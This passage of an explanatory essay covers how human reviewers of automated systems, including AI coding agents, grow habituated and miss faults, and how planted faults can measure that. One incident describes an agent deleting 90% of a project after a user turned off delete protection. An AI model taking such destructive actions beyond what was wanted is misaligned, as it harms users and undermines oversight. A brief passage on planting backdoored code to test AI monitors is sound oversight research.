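The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the request is faulty than if it is sound. If 1% of payments are faulty and both errors cost the same, the threshold for rejecting a payment is 99, so the reviewer should reject only on very strong evidence. If a false alarm instead costs €2.50 for a check and a miss costs €5,000, the threshold falls to 99 × 2.5 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.05. The reviewer should then hold the payment unless the evidence is more than 20 times as probable for a sound payment as for a faulty one. A reviewer who considers how rare faults are but ignores these costs will approve far too many payments.

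Another cause is early quitting. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared over a long session and found that people gave up sooner on images without a target when targets were rare. For a payments reviewer, quitting early is a form of skimming, because it means approving before reaching the field with the fault.

Some misses may be accidental key presses. Someone who has pressed "absent" 50 times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A short delay before a payment goes out, with a button to take the approval back, would be an easy way to catch accidental approvals, but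 it wouldn't help a reviewer who never saw the fault.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half contained cancer, they missed about 12%.

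People in these experiments searched for something in a picture rather than comparing account numbers. Nobody appears to have measured how the frequency of faults affects reviewers using an approval screen. The experiments still suggest a testable prediction that when nearly every request in a queue is sound, reviewers will decide faster, reject fewer sound requests and approve a larger share of the faulty ones.

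The effect is also hard to remove. In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, which is one argument for putting seeded faults into the queue.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* measures what happens as people review more and more work from AI agents. It covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on GitHub over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests.

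| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22%. The share of reviews in which the person only commented, without approving or requesting changes, fell from about 61% to 52%. Most of the extra approvals therefore seem to have replaced comment-only reviews rather than rejections.

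The 14.5-point rise may overstate how much individuals changed. The researchers sorted reviews by their position in each reviewer's history and divided the pooled list into tenths. If they used the raw position number, the last tenth would contain only reviews by people who had done a great many, and those people may have been more lenient from the start. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews avoids most of this problem, and in that comparison the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

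Either habituation or better code could explain the rise. All four main agents received updates in 2025. If their work improved, reviewers should have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

The researchers offer evidence against the idea that approval of agent-written pull requests rose because the agents' code improved. The typical size of a pull request did not fall, so the tasks did not become visibly smaller, but code can improve without getting shorter. In the same projects, approval of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose. This suggests that reviewers did not become lenient about everything, but it would also be expected if the agents improved and people did not.

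The paper's best argument is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If agents had simply improved over the year, the date should have been the better predictor. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with a typical history of 17 reviews. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, in which case the code they received would improve with their experience.

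Justified trust is another possible explanation. A reviewer who has found few faults in an agent's work has some reason to check the next piece less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* argues that trust alone would leave the depth of inspection unchanged, and treats the fall in comments as a sign of habituation. That argument is weak, because trusting a colleague lets a reviewer check less. Reviewers who became more approving did comment less, but an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, whatever the reason for the approval.

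The median time from the opening of a request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers probably did not spend the extra time reading. They may have had more work waiting, which would have given them a reason to hurry once they started.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find out which approved changes were faulty. If the number of faults per approved change stayed level or fell, the extra approvals were probably justified, but if it rose, reviewers were letting more faults through.

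### Claude Code and the 93% approval rate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of these prompts and that all the clicking leads to approval fatigue. Writers on AI agents often cite the figure as proof that people approve without reading.

The 93% approval rate shows that refusals are uncommon but, like any approval rate, it doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests. A reviewer who refused 7% of prompts at random would have the same rate and would let nearly all the bad actions through.

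The figure also covers only the prompts that people received. Many users create rules that allow some commands without asking, so the remaining prompts are not a representative sample of what the agent does. And because the figure is a share of prompts, not of people, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, and adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a much higher rejection rate. People may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

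The same article reports an experiment that is much more informative than either approval rate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

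This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated approvals weaken review, but even the early figure is very low, so most of the failure was present before 50 prompts could have tired anyone. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth before they saw it. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, since the article explains its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

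### How programmers answer permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners what they do when a prompt appears, which the approval rates do not show. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
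| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. A better permission prompt would not help with deadline pressure, which is separate from habituation and fatigue.

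In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, paying little attention to routine prompts might do little harm. But these answers fit poorly with Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people who skim may not know what they have missed.

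Some people stop answering prompts altogether, as many users did in the file-damage reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses. People often make this choice gradually. When one agent asked to change a word in a single file, its prompt included an option never to ask about that editing command again. In another case, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

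These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often switching off prompts leads to damage. Anthropic's figures do show that the practice is common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

If people can turn the review step off, a remedy that makes approvals slower or more annoying may improve each decision but leave fewer decisions reviewed. A payments company can forbid turning review off, but its reviewers can still find quicker ways to satisfy the rules.

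Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A tool that learns from a user's past clicks could classify an action as one they want allowed, when they were only tired of being asked.

### How well the remedies are supported

Sending reviewers fewer requests addresses the cause of the problem, but some requests will always remain. The table lists five ways to keep up scrutiny of those. None of them appears to have been tested on people who approve an automated system's actions over hundreds of decisions.

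| Remedy | Evidence from related tasks | Status for approval queues |
|---|---|---|
| Varied appearance | Slower habituation over five days and three weeks | Promising but untested |
| Required written reason | Little, and mostly discouraging | Only proposed |
| Deciding before seeing the system's answer | Less acceptance of wrong AI advice in one session | Untested over many decisions |
| Rotation and breaks | Partial recovery of attention overnight | Only proposed |
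| Second reviewer | Mixed | Only proposed for AI agents |

### Varied appearance

Varying the appearance of a request has the best evidence of the five, because it slowed the decline in people's behavior as well as in their visual attention. In an experiment by José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón (2007), people also ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions.

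These studies tested warnings with a short message, but a payment request has several fields that a reviewer must find and compare. If the account number moves around the screen, the reviewer will waste time looking for it. It is safer to keep the fields in place and change something around them, such as the colour of the frame.

Random variation also carries no information. If the frame turns red on a random quarter of requests, reviewers will soon learn that red means nothing. A red frame that appears only when the account has changed gives them a reason to keep noticing it, and *The Fog of Warnings* supports making the important message look different from the routine ones. This works only while the red frame is rare and usually justified. If most changed accounts are harmless, reviewers may get used to red frames as well.

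### A required written reason

A reviewer who has to explain an approval may look more carefully first. Mitchell and colleagues propose that software for AI agents ask the user, at important moments, what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. They drew the idea from earlier research and did not test it.

The nearest evidence comes from Hussain and colleagues' review of drug alerts, which found no clear evidence that requiring a reason for each override helped. Doctors who gave "will monitor" as their reason often left no sign of having done so. People can learn to enter an acceptable phrase as easily as they learn to click a button.

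The comparison is imperfect, since an override reason justifies going against the system and an approval reason justifies going along with it. But there is no obvious reason why approval reasons would be harder to fake. Giving them also takes considerable time. If each reason takes 20 seconds, 120 requests need 40 minutes a day.

A company that wants to try this should ask for a fact that the reviewer can get only by doing the check, such as whom they phoned about a changed account. Such a question is harder to answer by habit than "Why are you approving this?", and an auditor can verify the answer.

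### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

Placing the system's recommendation below the facts is a mild way to discourage reviewers from simply agreeing with it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested stronger methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice, some of it wrong.

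Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for the advice, click to ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then revise that choice. The people who faced these obstacles accepted less of the wrong advice, though they still accepted some.

The main comparison pooled the three obstacles, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first. People disliked the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The experiment was also short, and after a thousand payments a reviewer may enter "approve" as a first decision as automatically as they would have clicked it afterwards.

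A request for approval usually consists of the system's answer, so a reviewer cannot judge a proposed payment without seeing that answer. The company can hide the system's recommendation and its reasons, but that is a smaller change than the one Buçinca and colleagues tested. For an unusual payment, a reviewer could read the invoice and enter the supplier and amount before seeing the system's proposal. For a code change, a reviewer could list the files it should affect before opening it.

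Deciding too far ahead may be counterproductive. In Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, people who wrote general rules before the day began let through more overreach than people who answered every prompt. A first decision is probably more useful when it is about the case under review.

### Rotation and breaks

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work. It also suggests a second look when someone approves a long run of requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and moving people between work with and without AI. Neither paper tested these measures.

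The scanner experiment gives some support for breaks. After a night away from a warning, people regained about half of the attention they had lost that day. This result doesn't show whether a ten-minute coffee break, which is what most workplaces would introduce, would also help.

A large trial in England's breast screening programme found no benefit from changing the order in which mammograms were read. Two readers examine each mammogram, usually in the same order within a batch, so both might be tired when they reach the last ones. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader examine some batches in reverse order. In almost 1.2 million women, the cancer detection rate was 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. This suggests that detection did not fall much within a batch, though the readers were specialists and could choose when to take breaks.

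Rotating reviewers would reduce the number of requests each person sees but not the share that are sound. If three people split the payments queue, 98 in 100 of the requests each one sees will still be sound, and the low-prevalence effect gives no reason to expect them to miss fewer faults. A new reviewer also knows less about the suppliers or the code. Rotation seems most likely to help where the work is repetitive and needs little background, and where one person has clearly stopped reading.

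### A second reviewer

Many companies already require two people to approve a large payment, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second human check for consequential actions by AI agents. The arithmetic looks attractive. If each reviewer misses 40% of faults and they work independently, then:

faults that both miss = 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

If they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 40% with a second reviewer. Real pairs will fall somewhere in between. Two people who look at the same screen, skip the same field and expect the same number to be right will probably stay close to 40%. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had failed to report and to follow its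 wrong instructions.

A second reviewer is more useful if they check something different from the first. One person could check that the company owes the money while another, who maintains the supplier records, checks the account. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision before making their own, because a colleague's approval is another reason to skip the check. They also should not gain from the payment going through, a condition Mitchell and colleagues recommend for oversight generally.

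Cost limits second reviews to a small part of the queue. In the payments example, a second five-minute check on each of the ten unusual payments takes 50 minutes a day. If the second reviewer catches half of the faults the first one misses, the check is well worth it at €5,000 per diverted payment. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first has signed, the company pays for a check that catches nothing more, and it may trust the extra signature more than it should.

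## Testing whether approvals catch faults

A company can shorten its payment screen, cut the number of requests and give its reviewers breaks, and still not know how many wrong payments they approve. The figures its software already collects about their work can look good even when the reviewers miss most faults.

### What organisations usually count

The approval rate barely moves when reviewers stop catching faults, because faults are rare. If payments reviewers override fewer of the system's proposals, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether people disagree less with an AI agent as its work becomes more complex. That is a better warning sign, because even an improving agent should not get the fewest objections to its hardest work.

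A very fast decision shows that the reviewer didn't read the request, but a reviewer can also take a long time to decide without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for decisions that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for complex requests that take no longer than simple ones. Practice alone could explain the faster decisions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each one stays open, how often reviewers escalate or override, and what share of planted errors they detect. Only the last figure directly measures whether reviewers catch faults, though the others can help explain a bad result.

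### Measuring alert fatigue

Medical researchers have rarely measured whether people respond correctly to alerts. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, 12 reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates and ten acceptance rates. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. One review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't show that anyone has it.

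Ray and colleagues propose a measure: a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. They describe it as hypothetical and call for studies to test it. Those studies would have to account for other possible causes of a fall, such as a busy season.

Measuring how much reviewers' performance has declined can be misleading, because the baseline may be unknown or already poor. A hospital that has used the same alerts for ten years has no record of how its doctors responded when the alerts were new. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and a measure of decline would miss those failures.

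Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing different types of alert. If fatigue is causing the overrides, the rates should be similarly high for all types. They cite a study in which override rates varied considerably by type, and drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. That suggests doctors misjudge these alerts or the alerts are poorly designed. Making the severity of an interaction clearer might then help more than cutting the number of alerts.

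The payments company can make the same comparison. If reviewers miss most wrong account numbers but few wrong amounts, the company should look at the screen and at what reviewers know. If they begin to miss more errors of every kind, fatigue or growing trust is more likely to be the cause.

### Planting known faults

To calculate any of these rates, someone has to know which requests were faulty. A seeded fault is an error the company deliberately puts into the queue, so it knows that request is faulty and can record what the reviewer does with it.

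The result gives the unsafe approval rate, which means little without the legitimate approval rate, because an interface can lower unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. Hossain and colleagues therefore report both rates. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
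| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Approves 19 in 20 at random | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Reads the requests | 10% | 98% | 88 points |

A reviewer who decides without looking approves faulty and sound requests at the same rate, so the difference between the two approval rates shows how well a reviewer tells faulty requests from sound ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the difference was 37 points with the bare prompt and 62 with the organised version. This measure gives equal weight to approving a faulty request and rejecting a sound one, so a company still has to consider how much harm each error does.

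Testers can use ordinary work to measure the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of sound requests that a reviewer approves. Nearly all requests are sound and reviewers reject few of them, so a second person can check every rejection. A reviewer who handles 980 sound requests and rejects 22 of them has a rate of 97.8%. Adding some requests that look odd but are correct also helps, such as a supplier's genuine new account with a record of the confirming phone call. Otherwise a reviewer can score well by rejecting anything unusual.

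### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the longest experience with seeded faults, but the idea is older than airport screening. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the work of radar monitors and factory inspectors.

In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. If not, staff search the bag. A screener who does not respond within a set time gets a message that they missed a projected image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, 2005).

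Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The machines were set to project a threat onto a target of 2.9% of bags.

The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study is useful support for the method.

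However, screeners' hit rate on projected images overstated their performance. In covert tests their hit rate was lower, at 79%. Buser and colleagues suggest that some projections are unrealistically easy. A company should likewise expect its reviewers to do worse on real faults than on seeded ones, unless it has made the seeded faults as hard to spot as real ones.

The airport data also lack a false alarm rate, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. The researchers could not calculate the rate because the machines counted all rejected bags together, including those that staff stopped because of liquids or electronics.

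It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better at finding threats. It makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and both should help, given what is known about the low-prevalence effect. The hit rate rose over the four years, but the study had no comparison group working without projection, and the rise could also have come from training, experience or better hiring. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year.

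### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose that a payments reviewer catches every seeded fault. The company still cannot conclude that the reviewer never misses one, because a clean result could be luck. If the true miss rate is *m* and the company seeds *n* faults, then:

chance of no misses = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which the chance of a clean result is 5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. This miss rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. The last column below is based on one reviewer receiving two seeded faults per working day.

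| Seeded faults, none missed | True miss rate could still be | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 |
| 30 | 10% | 15 |
| 100 | 3% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 |

The difference between a 10% and a 3% miss rate matters when each mistake is expensive. A reviewer who makes 26,000 decisions a year, with 2% of requests faulty, receives 520 diverted payments. At €5,000 each, missing 10% of them (52 payments) would cost €260,000, while missing 3% (about 16) would cost €78,000. A test with only 30 faults cannot rule out a 10% miss rate.

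Most reviewers will miss some seeded faults. If a reviewer misses 15 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate is about 9% to 23%.

Detecting a decline in a reviewer's performance takes many faults. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 of 50 faults in the first quarter and 20 of 50 a year later. The miss rate has risen from 20% to 40%, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. A much smaller decline would be hard to distinguish from chance with so few faults.

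A team can collect results faster by pooling them across reviewers. Five people with two seeded faults a day each would produce 100 results in ten working days. But a team miss rate of 20% could mean that everyone misses one fault in five, or that one person misses every fault they are shown and the other four miss none. The company would respond very differently to each, so it should look at each person's results before relying on the average.

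### Where to put the faults

A catch rate depends on the faults in the test. Suppose that reviewers catch 48 of 50 wrong amounts and 10 of 50 wrong account numbers, or 58% overall. If nine in ten real faults are wrong account numbers, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is:

(0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 96%) = 28%

The company should therefore record results for each type of fault and weight them by how common each type is in practice. It can estimate those frequencies from past errors, which also make good seeded faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures.

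The company should put some faults in fields that reviewers rarely read, which it can identify from its logs. Nobody knows how often real errors occur in these fields because they have gone unchecked. The company should score these results separately, since they test whether a field belongs somewhere more visible and would distort an estimate of the overall catch rate. If reviewers miss every wrong due date because it sits in a closed panel, the company can move the field, have software check the date, or accept the late fees.

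The company should also choose at random when the faults appear, making sure to include the end of the day and long runs of sound payments. If all the faults appear on Monday mornings, the test will measure only how carefully people review at that time.

A fault placed directly in a reviewer's queue doesn't test whether the software would have sent it to a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) addresses this problem at AI companies, where AI monitors do most of the checking and less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and counting the share that both the monitors and the people miss.

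The same test would suit a company that lets most payments pass automatically. If its software sends 80% of faulty payments to a reviewer, who catches 70% of those, the two together catch 56%. Testing the reviewer alone would overstate the catch rate by 14 percentage points.

### Keeping a seeded fault from doing harm

A seeded fault that reaches the bank is a real loss. The payments company could take these precautions:

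1. Keep the list of seeded requests where reviewers cannot see it. The software that sends instructions to the bank should check this list last and drop any payment on it.

2. Test that block before any reviewer sees a seeded fault.

3. Use accounts that the company itself owns as the wrong account numbers. If the block fails, the money stays in the company. There should be several of these accounts, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

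4. Tell the reviewer that it was a test as soon as they decide, and before they phone the supplier. Then show the real payment again with the correct details, as the airport machines do with a bag.

5. Remove seeded requests from the accounts, the supplier records and any data used to train the system.

Immediate feedback also teaches reviewers what to look for, which is usually welcome. A company that wants to know how people review without this help can delay the feedback until the end of the test, as long as nobody acts on the false details in the meantime.

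Other settings need different precautions. A test of approvals for an AI agent can show the reviewer a dangerous command that the software is unable to run. A hospital should not put a false blood result into a real patient's record, because another doctor might treat the patient based on it. Using a fictional patient in a separate test system is safer, though doctors may then guess that it is a test.

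### Objections to seeding

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test reviewers, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. Reviewers under pressure to catch planted errors may learn what the tests look like and neglect everything else.

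The airport results are a good reason not to rank individuals on a few tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They give 0.7 as a minimum for comparing groups and recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. On average, reaching 0.7 took 125 projected images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. At two seeded faults a day, a payments reviewer would need 107 working days to reach 214. These numbers come from one airport and might differ for a payments team, but 30 faults are unlikely to be enough to judge one person fairly.

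The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. A payments company would do better to tell staff that it plants faults, and to use the results to improve the screen and the workload, not to decide pay. It may still have to act if one person misses nearly every planted fault over a long period.

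Another objection is that seeded faults look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visual artifacts in about one in six projected images. These had a small effect on detection compared with other factors, and the researchers concluded that the method should still work. They also found that projecting threats onto moderately complex bags can reduce the artifacts. But Buser and colleagues cite a report that screeners sometimes recognise projections because they look artificial. A payments reviewer might notice that test invoices always have round amounts. Making each seeded fault by changing one field in a copy of a real payment would leave fewer clues.

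The hardest objection to answer is that seeding faults changes the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who know faults are common look harder, so they can score well during a test and then catch fewer faults after it ends. On the redesigned payment screen, about ten payments a day need a careful check. Adding two seeded faults a day would make one in six of these fake. The company could seed one every other day instead, but collecting 30 results for one reviewer would then take 60 working days.

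If the company seeds faults permanently, reviewers always work at the raised fault rate, so the score reflects how the review step normally runs. People may still come to treat every fault as a drill. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports no projection. When a payments reviewer flags a real request, the message should therefore read "This is not a test. Phone the supplier", so that nobody mistakes it for an all-clear.

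Covert tests partly solve this problem. Airports still use them because they cover the whole checkpoint, including hand searches. An auditor could pose as a supplier, email the payments company a false notice of new bank details, and see whether anyone stops it before payment.

### Decisions that take a second

Seeding faults takes weeks, but decision times are available immediately and are sometimes alarming enough to act on. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a review system at Cigna, a large US health insurer. The software checked whether each patient's tests and treatments were on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If they were not, it proposed refusing payment on medical grounds and sent the case to a company doctor to sign.

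Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor described clearing 50 in ten seconds. In many states, insurance rules require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

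Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors denying claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to answer further questions. It added that its reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna members later sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

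Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors added almost no check of their own. The list could still have been right about most claims, and the documents do not show how many of the refused treatments patients needed.

Appeals would not have revealed this either. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, and the bills were typically a few hundred dollars, which many patients would pay to avoid the trouble of appealing. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that a review step works, especially when complaining takes more effort than the decision is worth.

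A company can use decision time in the same limited way. If comparing an account number with a confirmed record takes at least 15 seconds, a reviewer who approves a changed account in three seconds has not made the comparison. The company should count how many decisions fall below that minimum. It should also record when reviewers approve requests in batches, because the average time per request doesn't show whether anyone opened one.

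### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
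- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene or stop the system.

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

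These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that proposes supplier payments probably does not count as high-risk.

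Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention seeded faults. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but not whether they can realistically do it at each decision. A company could train its reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they could still approve nine faults in ten. The share of seeded faults that reviewers catch would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

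### Does required review make faulty systems look safe?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight that most of the policies ask for. The policies then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and the review makes the algorithm seem legitimate without correcting its decisions.

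Green would first require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

His argument is strongest where reviewers cannot independently tell when the system is wrong, as when an official sees a score for how likely someone is to reoffend. It is weaker for payments, because a reviewer can compare the account number with a confirmed record. But the demand for evidence is reasonable in both cases, and seeded faults are one way for a payments company to meet it.

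### Who gets the blame

A review step also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in Elish's account absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

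One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room indicator showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed it was closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

A payments reviewer can end up in the same position. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the log will contain the reviewer's name and the time of approval, but it may not show that the screen had no confirmed account number to compare, or that the manager expected 120 decisions before lunch. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, but the doctors' signatures were on the letters to patients.

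A reviewer who has time, a clear screen and the authority to refuse, but approves without looking, has failed to do the job and can fairly be blamed. Investigators can check whether blame is fair in a particular case by seeding the same fault for other reviewers. If most of them also miss it, punishing the first reviewer will not prevent another loss.

### The case for keeping a human signature

Green and Elish give good reasons to distrust a signature, but removing it also has drawbacks. Software catches the faults that someone wrote a rule for or trained it to recognise, but a person may notice something nobody anticipated, such as news that a supplier has just gone bankrupt. Even a reviewer who catches one expensive fault in ten may save more than the review costs.

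A signature can also help the people affected by a decision. In the Cigna case, the company sent a patient named Nick van Terheyden a signed letter refusing to pay $350 for a blood test. He is a physician, and the vague wording made him suspect that the doctor who signed it had not looked closely. He appealed and lost, and Cigna paid only after an outside doctor found the test medically necessary. Most people would not have persisted for the seven months this took, but the signature at least let him argue that a doctor was supposed to have reviewed his claim.

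Requiring human review also gives regulators something to enforce. Maryland's insurance authority told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. If the law had allowed software to refuse claims by itself, the 1.2-second reviews would not have raised a question of compliance.

These benefits depend on what the reviewer signs for. "Approved" could mean that the reviewer checked all 40 fields or none. An auditor can check a more specific statement, such as "I compared this account number with the record confirmed on 3 March", and signing it does not make the reviewer answerable for a tax rule in the software. Someone else should sign for the rules, the workload and the screen design.

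Reviewers also need the power to act on their doubts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers of AI agents be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, reverse actions it has prepared and pause a workflow. It also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need for review. If reviewers have these powers and still miss most seeded faults, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard until it has fixed the review step.
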